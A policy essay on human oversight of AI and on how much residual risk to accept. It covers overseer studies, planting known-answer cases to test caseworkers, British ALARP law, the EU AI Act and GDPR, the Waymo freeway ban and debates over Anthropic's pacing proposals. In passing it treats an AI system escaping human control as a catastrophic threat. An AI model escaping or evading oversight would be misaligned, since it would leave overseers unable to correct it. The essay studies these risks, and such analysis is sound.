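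Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into questions that an organisation can answer. On information, they ask whether it reaches the overseer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For example, appeal results might be in a database she cannot open, or in a part of a report she does not read. She might also take a fall in appeals as good news when people are appealing less because the letters no longer give reasons. On intervention, they ask whether she can act and whether the action is feasible at that moment.

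They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a danger that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. That finding is useful, but it is also a warning about the framework, because the framework recommends at least three layers of oversight. The trial shows that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it do less harm.

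A small study suggests that even willing overseers may misunderstand the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant who looked for students the AI might wrongly fail had a better experience.

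When the participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests so that nobody would feel obliged to check them all. All four wanted to sort or group the answers and concentrate on the important ones. Faas and colleagues drew 12 considerations for designers from this, on matters such as variety, feedback and contact with colleagues. Some have drawbacks. A friendly, human-like AI might make the work less lonely but the overseer less critical, and a list that starts with the AI's least confident answers steers people away from its confident mistakes. The study gathered opinions about the work and did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

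### Cases with known answers

An agency can test how well its caseworkers oversee a model by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which implies that the test must include two kinds of case. Some planted files should carry a wrong flag, to show how many of the model's errors a caseworker corrects. Others should carry a correct flag, to show how often she overrules the model when it is right. If every planted flag were wrong, a caseworker who rejected all of them would get a perfect score.

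The planted files should resemble the model's real mistakes. The agency could take old cases settled by a full investigation, change the names and mix them into the normal queue, with software that stops decisions on them from affecting anyone's payments. It could also send two groups of caseworkers the same file with a different nationality on each copy, to test for the kind of bias that recruiters and bankers failed to resist. Staff should know that some files are planted, but not which ones.

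A small sample of planted errors gives only a rough measure of a caseworker's accuracy. A caseworker who corrects 20 of 40 scores 50%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%. With 400 planted errors across the whole office, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%. Planting that many takes 16 months at 25 a month, so a small agency should measure the office as a whole and avoid ranking individuals. Rare mistakes are even harder to measure. A caseworker who wrongly clears 3% of genuine frauds has a 30% chance of catching all 40 planted ones.

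Planting cases also changes what it measures. If a model errs once in 1,000 files and the agency plants an error in every 50, staff meet errors about 20 times as often and will probably pay more attention. The extra attention helps while the planting continues, but the score no longer applies once it stops. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted files, or come to distrust the model, as Bainbridge warned. And the agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so a good score is no evidence that staff would notice a new kind. The heart-sound study similarly used cases with known answers and exposed a serious weakness in one experiment, but no long trial shows whether regular testing keeps reviewers alert for years.

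Before the first test, the agency has to decide what result would make it act. If reviewers catch far fewer errors than managers assumed when approving the model, the agency can give reviewers more time, limit the model to simpler claims or withdraw it. Someone other than the manager who set the daily target should have the authority to make that choice.

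## How much remaining risk is worth accepting for the benefits?

When an agency decides in advance which test result would make it withdraw a model, it also decides how many wrongful refusals it will accept. Several rules could set that number, and they give different results. Under the simplest, expected net benefit, the agency multiplies every possible gain and loss by its probability, adds them up, and goes ahead if the total is positive. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of its playbook on AI risk, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice, but British safety law requires more.

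### Gross disproportion

In Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), a case about a mine roof, the Court of Appeal in London interpreted a law that required "reasonably practicable" safety measures. The court held that an owner could omit a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice it required and the risk it would avert.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still applies this test. It expects firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a firm must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even when its cost exceeds its benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could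 kill 150 people would not.

HSE has no formula for the cases in between, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis records some rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors have used since a 1987 inquiry. Under these rules, costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

The imaginary welfare office shows when the rules give different answers. Suppose a claimant receives €800 a month, so a wrongful refusal that lasts a year costs her €9,600. Restoring the half hour per file took about 1.6 staff hours for each lasting refusal it prevented. At €40 an hour, that is about €64, and any sensible rule would require it. Even with the half hour restored, 15 people a month remain wrongly refused. If an outside investigation of every refusal would prevent ten of those, it would be worth €96,000 a month to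 claimants. If it cost €150,000 a month, it would fail an expected net benefit test but be required under a gross disproportion factor of two. At €250,000, the agency could decline under a factor of two but not under a factor of ten.

HSE's factors are for deaths and injuries at work, so this is only an analogy. The test also has critics, including Lord Mance, who criticised it in a later case, Baker, according to SHP Online. It gives less guidance on AI than on mines, because inspectors usually decide by comparing a firm with established good practice. Where a technology is too new to have any, HSE compares the risk with the sacrifice directly, which requires estimates of both.

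### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act sets a different test for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in essential public services. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout a system's life. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) summarises this as identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimating how likely they are, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider, usually the developer, must then reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible. The residual risk, for each hazard and for the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable".

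The article does not say how much risk is acceptable, or to whom. One provider might accept 15 lasting wrongful refusals in 10,000 claims and another might not, and each could defend its judgement. Fry, following the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, points out that every risk-based regulator has to decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, even if it never admits it.

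Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design and development or adequate technical information. The developer of the welfare model could write in the instructions that each file needs half an hour, but it could not make the agency drop its ten-minute target. Other parts of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, have to deal with the risk that target creates.

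### Precaution and the price of doing without

The precautionary principle has a mild form and a strong one. Under the mild form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Few people object to that. The strong form requires anyone introducing a technology to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others have replied that this rules out every option, because doing without a technology is dangerous too.

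Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on that reply. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, although building it too fast would be reckless. The comparison is fair only if it includes other ways of getting the same benefit. In its playbook, NIST asks organisations to consider viable alternatives that do not use AI. Without the welfare model, an office could still look for fraud by asking employers for pay records, as Australian officials did before Robodebt.

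At the end of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow ranked technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and by what it would cost to replace them. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, whose dangers he thought outweighed any reasonable benefit. He would restrict rather than abandon some shipping and genetic engineering, because society either could not easily do without them or had a great deal to gain from them. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, airliners, mines and highways.

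This rule is attractive because it can be applied without an accident rate, which Perrow's theory could not supply, but that is also its main defect. Perrow would have closed the nuclear plants and kept the coal-fired ones, although coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity through air pollution. His rule gives much more weight to an accident that kills thousands in a day than to steady harm.

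AI has no single place in this ranking either, since a model that drafts letters is something to tolerate and one that could launch missiles might be something to abandon. People who agree that the most advanced models have catastrophic potential still disagree about how much would be lost by going without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", which in effect puts AI in Perrow's middle group. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström would stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

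### Driverless taxis on the freeway

Driverless taxis are an easier case because crashes are common enough to count. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

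An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 compared with 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, which evidently had not worked.

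*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published the day before the order, cited resistance to self-driving cars as an example of defending the status quo at the expense of progress. Waymo's average crash rate is a poor guide to how its cars behave in a freeway closure, so a simple net-benefit calculation based on that average is weak evidence that California made its roads more dangerous. Even in ordinary driving, Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a lot with its surroundings. The insurance institute found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

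Suppose, to use invented figures, that the order shifts 10 million miles of freeway travel a year to human drivers, who have one injury crash per million miles. If Waymo's cars also have 82% fewer injury crashes on freeways, the order causes about eight extra injury crashes a year. A single car that hits a road crew at speed could injure as many people. The regulator could not know how likely that was, but it knew that Waymo had tried and failed to fix the fault.

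The order was also narrow. Waymo kept its city service, with more than half a million rides a week, and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It can resume freeway service once it shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order applied the strong precautionary principle to one kind of road after a repeated fault, and it seems to me hard to improve on. If the same principle had kept all driverless cars off the road from the start, the crashes that Waymo has avoided would have happened.

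Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* that human drivers are a reasonable starting benchmark but that the cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" for the service to expand. He also warned that Waymo keeps changing its software, so safety data from past driving may not apply to its current cars. A stricter standard for a large fleet makes some sense, because one bad update can affect every car at once. But delaying the cars until they meet that standard would leave more of the driving to people, who crash more.

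Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*. Whether the city is safer depends on how much human driving the taxis replace. At the insurance institute's rates, a million Waymo miles add 1.28 crashes, and people would have to drive about 315,000 fewer miles to offset them. If less than roughly a third of Waymo's mileage replaces human driving, total crashes rise even though Waymo crashes less often per mile than human drivers do.

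### A small chance of an enormous loss

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe by counting past cases, but whether a technology is worth its risk can depend on that probability. Suppose a technology produces 100 units of benefit a year and has a small chance of causing a loss of 200,000 units. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the expected annual loss is 200 units and the net result is −100. If it is 0.01%, the expected loss is 20 and the net result is +80. The break-even point is 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000.

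As with nuclear weapons, a record without catastrophes barely helps to tell these cases apart. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 2,000, an observer would need about 6,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. A hundred independent copies of the system would take 60 years to build up that record, and developers replace their models long before then. Fry argues that some AI technologies do not pose "risks" in the strict sense, because nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm.

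An analyst can still average the two rates, weighting each by how likely it seems. Someone who thinks they are equally likely gets an average of 0.055% and a net result of −10. Someone who thinks the lower rate is three times as likely as the higher gets a net result of +35. So two reasonable people with slightly different hunches reach opposite conclusions, and the arithmetic makes both conclusions look more rigorous than they are.

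A safeguard can matter more than a better estimate. Suppose that one costs 30 units a year and removes nine-tenths of the risk.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe before the safeguard | Net result without it | Net result with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −100 | +50 |
| 0.01% | +80 | +68 |

With the safeguard, the technology is worth having at either rate. If the lower rate is the true one, the safeguard costs 30 units a year and prevents an expected loss of only 18, so a pure cost-benefit rule would reject it. The British rule, with a gross disproportion factor of two, would require the safeguard at either rate, which is a good argument for that rule when nobody knows the probability. HSE also advises firms to vary doubtful assumptions, such as how often an event occurs, to see whether the conclusion changes.

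The conclusion does not hold under every assumption. If the annual risk without the safeguard is 1%, the net result with the safeguard is −130. It is also a guess that a safeguard removes nine-tenths of a risk nobody has observed, and safeguards that can fail for the same reason reduce risk less than their designers expect.

### Preventing the disaster or coping with it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky divided safety measures into anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, and resilience, which means being able to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, because people predict badly and money spent on the wrong danger is wasted. He thought anticipation made sense for well-understood dangers that people had good reason to expect.

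Suppose an agency faces ten possible kinds of failure. It has the resources either to prevent three of them completely or to halve the damage from whichever one happens. If all ten are equally likely and equally harmful, prevention removes 30% of the expected loss and resilience removes 50%. If the agency knows that one kind accounts for 80% of the loss, preventing that one and two others removes at least 80%, so prevention is better. But resilience doesn't help with a loss that leaves nobody able to recover.

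Like Wildavsky, Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risk and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to depend on making every model behave as intended or on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

Amodei puts more weight on anticipation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that with the right choices "we can make them very small". His outline for legislation includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under this limit, a developer could not use a much stronger new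 model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström calculates that the wait would add 84 days over six generations of models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good engineering and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable. I think this criticism of the essay is right. Amodei argues persuasively that choices change the size of the risk, but he doesn't show that the available choices make it small enough.

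The two strategies partly overlap. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which would make those systems more resistant to unpredicted attacks.

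The welfare office should rely mainly on resilience, since it can restore a payment and learn from the mistake. The case for anticipation is much stronger for an AI system that escapes human control, because waiting to learn from the first failure is a terrible plan. But anticipation works best on familiar dangers, and losing control of an AI system is an unfamiliar one.

### Whose risk, and whose benefit?

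These sums all add one person's gain to another person's loss. Perrow sorted potential victims into four groups: a system's operators, other people who work in it or use it, bystanders, and future generations. The first two groups usually get something in return for the risk and have some choice about it. Unlike a Waymo passenger, a worker repairing Route 101 has not accepted the risk from the car. She may still benefit as a pedestrian elsewhere in the city, since Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

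The welfare office is less fair, because each refusal that costs a claimant €9,600 saves the agency the same amount. In the agency's accounts, the rushed office's 120 lasting mistakes a month therefore look like a saving of €1.15 million. A treasury that counted only public money would wrongly conclude that the rushed office was better.

With a catastrophe, the gap between private and public interest is wider still. The technology discussed earlier has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing 200,000 units. If one company receives the whole yearly benefit of 100 units but is worth only 5,000, it can lose no more than that, however much damage it does. Its expected loss is 5 units a year, so its expected net gain is 95, while society as a whole has an expected net loss of 100. The company's managers could calculate honestly and still go ahead. This is one reason to doubt that developers should set the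 pace themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes that argument about Amodei and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown.

Disclosure helps a little. NIST's playbook recognises that organisations may transfer risk as well as accept it, and recommends that they document the remaining risk to people who buy and use the system, but a benefits claimant neither buys nor uses it. The playbook also suggests collecting feedback from groups that a system may affect, but this does not by itself give them a say in how much risk to accept.

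### Does calling risk inherent excuse the people who create it?

Blaming the system for a harm can make it seem that nobody caused it. A minister can regret that no system is perfect, and a company can describe a death as an unavoidable result of progress. Perrow remarked that the system, not the operators, caused the accident at Three Mile Island. His remark shields the people in the control room from blame, but the plant's owner would be evading responsibility by saying the same thing.

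"Inherent" describes only the risk that remains after people have done what they reasonably could, so it does not excuse harm they could reasonably have prevented. In the rushed welfare office, 105 of the 120 lasting refusals came from a target that managers chose and could have changed for about €64 per refusal. At most, the other 15 were inherent in that design. British law rightly requires the mine owner to show that a further precaution was out of proportion to the risk, rather than requiring the miner to show that it was worth the money. HSE accepts that some harm will occur even when a firm has done enough, but the firm must still show that it did enough.

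In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability is not enough on its own, and the example of the company worth 5,000 units shows why.

A rule based on fault also gives the last 15 claimants nothing if the agency took every reasonable precaution. Paying them without proof of fault would cost €144,000 a month, or €14.40 for each of the 10,000 claims, provided that someone could find those claimants. The agency would then have to decide whether the model was still worth using after paying for its mistakes.

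## What do laws that require human oversight demand?

A claimant receives compensation only after someone has wrongly refused her claim. Lawmakers who want to catch the mistake earlier often require a person to oversee the machine. Their rules differ on who that person is and what they must be able to do, and few require an organisation to show that its overseers catch errors.

### What the overseer must be able to do

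The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore responsible for much of the residual risk that Article 9 lets a developer judge acceptable. The control-room operators Bainbridge described were in a similar position, because they were given the tasks that designers could not automate.

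The system must reach its buyer in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Staff at the rushed welfare office would do some of these better than others.

| Overseers must be able to | In the rushed welfare office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | A caseworker sees her own files but no overall pattern |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the manual might be enough |
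| Interpret the output correctly | Flags come without reasons |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can clear a flag |
| Stop the system safely | Only a supervisor can suspend the model |

Unusually for a law, the EU AI Act names a psychological tendency, automation bias. It requires only that developers enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the machine too much. Developers don't have to show that overseers rely on it less. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, so a developer could meet this requirement without changing how many errors overseers miss.

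Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from a camera in a station. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and half of those mistakes have a shared cause such as a blurred photograph, both will confirm the same false match about 1 time in 19, rather than the 1 in 100 expected if their mistakes were independent. The EU or a member state can also waive the two-person rule by law if it considers the rule disproportionate for police, migration, border or asylum work, where a false match can do great harm.

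### What the organisation must do

Article 26 covers the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them.

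Article 9 cannot make the welfare agency drop its ten-minute target. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring the agency to follow the developer's instructions. If those instructions specify half an hour per file, an agency that allows ten minutes breaks Article 26. But a developer selling to busy agencies has little reason to write such an instruction, and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The article's term "support" might include enough time, though this is not explicit. The article also does not mention the overseer's incentives, so it does not expressly forbid a target that rewards her for closing files.

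A deployer must suspend the system and alert the authorities if it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk. A similar duty would have helped during Robodebt, but this one falls on the organisation that wants the savings. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. If an appeal takes six months, an agency that keeps the logs only for the minimum period could delete evidence the claimant still needs.

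Many companies seem unprepared to show that they meet these duties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Article 26 describes the overseer, and national authorities can enforce it, but the law leaves most of the practical questions open. McClune (2026) overstates the gap in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complaining that nobody says who the overseer is, how she should do the job or how anyone will enforce it. McClune also cites a report that several contractors paid to grade OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, though their completed forms might have looked like proof of human review.

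### When the European rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit or public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
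| New AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system is "older" if it was on the market or in use before the date that would otherwise apply. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell it in 2031 without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Most AI products change faster than that, but the exemption still gives a developer a reason not to redesign a poor interface, because a significant change would make all the duties apply.

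The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to AI systems in general. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require training for overseers of high-risk systems.

### Adding a person does not exempt a system

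Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee approve each output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a high-risk system stays in that class even if a person takes part in its decisions. The rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could use a weak reviewer to escape the duty to provide a better one.

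The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. They cannot avoid a high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service if their marketing promotes those uses.

The Act also leaves a gap because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission notes that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. A European version of Robodebt might well fall outside the Act, since dividing a year's income by 26 is ordinary arithmetic. The EU's older data protection law could cover such a scheme because it is not limited to AI.

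### Decisions that people merely follow

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

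Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, adding a person can leave a claimant with fewer rights under the GDPR. Article 22 protects her if software mistakenly stops her payment by itself, but it may not apply if a caseworker spends ten minutes on the file and approves the same mistake. She then has to rely on whatever appeals national law provides. To prevent abuse of this rule, regulators reject token reviews and expect the reviewer to have authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains.

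The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid explaining the score by denying that it had decided anything, and the lender could say that a person had decided but would be unable to explain the score.

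The test in the SCHUFA ruling is what people do with a score, which is a big improvement on asking whether a person was present. But it also makes a credit agency's duties depend on its customers' habits, which the agency may not know. One bank may treat a score as decisive while another treats it as one fact among many.

Courts will also find it hard to tell from agreement rates alone whether people merely follow a machine. In the careful welfare office, caseworkers confirm 230 of the 500 flags, assuming they catch all 200 frauds. In the rushed office they confirm 350, or 70%. The higher rate suggests stronger reliance but doesn't prove it, because even a diligent caseworker would confirm every flag if the model were always right. Planting files with wrong flags would distinguish reliance from diligence, because only a caseworker who really checks would reject those flags.

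### Britain, Canada and South Korea

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature does not change its status. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the rules so that organisations can generally let a machine make significant decisions, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

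Britain has therefore made it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one, while giving organisations less reason to try. This can work well when the system is accurate, because a person who hears only appeals may leave fewer errors than one who reviews every decision. It works less well for people who don't know they can complain or are too ill to do so.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that determines which of four impact levels applies. Systems at the lower two levels, where effects are usually brief and reversible, may decide without direct human involvement. A person must make the final decision at the upper two levels, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

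This puts scarce human attention where a mistake would do the most damage. But high stakes do not make a reviewer effective, and she may add errors to the output of a very accurate system. The impact level is a good guide to how much the government should spend on oversight, but the government still needs to test whether the oversight works.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, to have people manage and supervise it and to keep records of their safety measures. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A company that breaches the EU duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The welfare office may not face large fines, however,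 because each EU country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

### Must anyone show that oversight works?

All of these laws produce some evidence about oversight, but it is mostly evidence that a procedure exists.

| Law | When a person must be involved | What an organisation may have to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | While a high-risk system is in use | An assessment of the oversight measures needed |
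| GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, or on request under some exceptions | That the person's involvement was real |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually on request, after the decision | That human involvement was meaningful, or that the safeguards exist |
| Canadian directive | In the final decision, at the upper two impact levels | A published impact assessment |
| South Korean Act | In managing high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures |

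None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A single minimum for every system would be a mistake, because reviewing tumour scans is a different task from reviewing job applications. A law could instead require each organisation to measure the share its own overseers catch and say what it would do if that share were too low. The World Economic Forum article argues for something similar, a "demonstrated ability to override the system".

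Ben Green examined these assumptions well before most of the current laws existed, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Some emphasise human discretion, letting officials depart from the algorithm's advice. Others require human involvement to be "meaningful", for instance by making sure that people understand the algorithm and can override it.

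Green's first objection is that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. Later experiments largely support this when the task is spotting a machine's mistakes, but the Swedish radiologists show that people and AI can work well together when the job suits them.

The second objection is that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools. Suppose a legislature is reluctant to approve an inaccurate risk score, but agrees after the vendor promises that an official will review every result. If the official then misses most of the errors, the agency still has its flawed tool, and the vendor can blame the official. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, observe that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know that a human is involved. They count this among the reasons for oversight, but the added trust is a problem if the human catches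 very few errors.

This second objection is harder to prove, because a survey of policies can't show which tools governments would have rejected without those policies. Robodebt is a counterexample to the strongest version, because the Australian government removed most human checks and launched the scheme anyway. A determined government may not need a reviewer to make a bad tool look acceptable. The objection is more convincing where officials have doubts about a tool and the promise of review reassures them.

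### Proof before use

Green would make institutions responsible for showing that oversight works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

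The welfare agency would have to test its caseworkers before launch, giving them ten minutes per file if that was what it planned to allow in practice. The test would predict far more lasting wrongful refusals than the legislature tolerates, so the legislature would reject the plan. The agency could then propose half an hour per file with written reasons, or a different way of finding fraud.

This would have exposed the problem before anyone lost a payment. But managers could still cut the time per file a year later, so approval should expire after a major change and the agency should keep testing. The tests would also cost money and delay useful tools. A small town cannot run a large trial for every piece of software, but towns using the same system could share one.

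Democratic review is the weaker half of the proposal. It gives the people affected a chance to object, but a majority may not care much about them. In the Netherlands, hostility to suspected benefit fraudsters ruined thousands of families. Parliament shared that hostility and might well have approved the risk model. Courts and anti-discrimination law would still have to protect people the majority dislikes.

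Green wrote about governments, and his second stage would be difficult to apply to a bank or a private employer. The first would be easier. A regulator could ask a bank for evidence that its loan officers correct the model's errors, much as it asks for evidence that the bank can survive a recession. Another objection is that the stages are unfair to new technology, since nobody makes an agency prove that its existing staff decide well without AI. The best answer is to measure both the existing staff's decisions and the new system's. If staff already make 300 mistakes where the new system would make 100, a long approval process does harm too.

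### The case for keeping the duties

Legal oversight duties can be worth having even if overseers miss many errors. They make a specific organisation responsible for the system, so it is harder for a developer and a user to keep blaming each other. They also create records, such as logs and reviewers' names, that investigators can start from, and a court can ask why a reviewer had only ten minutes. A caseworker who thinks her target is a bad idea can also argue that her employer may be breaking the law by setting it.

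People who receive a bad decision also need someone who can change it. A right to human intervention is most valuable when the machine's data are wrong or leave out something important, because the person affected often knows what is missing. This supports a strong appeals process, even where having a human check every output would achieve little.

Requiring human oversight does not guarantee these benefits. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) questions the assumption, common in recent American policies, that accountability stays intact as long as a person reviews the output. If the organisation can pass the blame to that person, the law has helped create one of Elish's moral crumple zones. The EU Act handles this reasonably well because its duties fall on developers and deployers, but an employer could still discipline an overseer for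 missing an error or for slowing down the queue by overriding too often.

Some financial regulators have begun to doubt that rules should require a person in each loop. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have suggested that firms retaining overall accountability matters more, according to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

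Finance shows why this is attractive. If a bank screens 100,000 payments an hour and a person spends ten seconds on each, the bank needs about 278 reviewers working at all times, and they can't learn much about a payment in ten seconds. An executive who is responsible for the whole system can limit the size of automated payments, pay for monitoring, or switch the system off. British financial rules already make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a firm.

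Holding an executive accountable works only if the regulator can discover what went wrong and the executive has something to lose. It also does little for a customer whom the bank has just wrongly refused a loan. A bank could let its model decide routine applications and give every refused applicant access to someone with the power to reverse the decision. One executive would then have to answer for how many refusals proved wrong, both among those appealed and in a sample of the rest.

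## How do national AI policies weigh risks against benefits?

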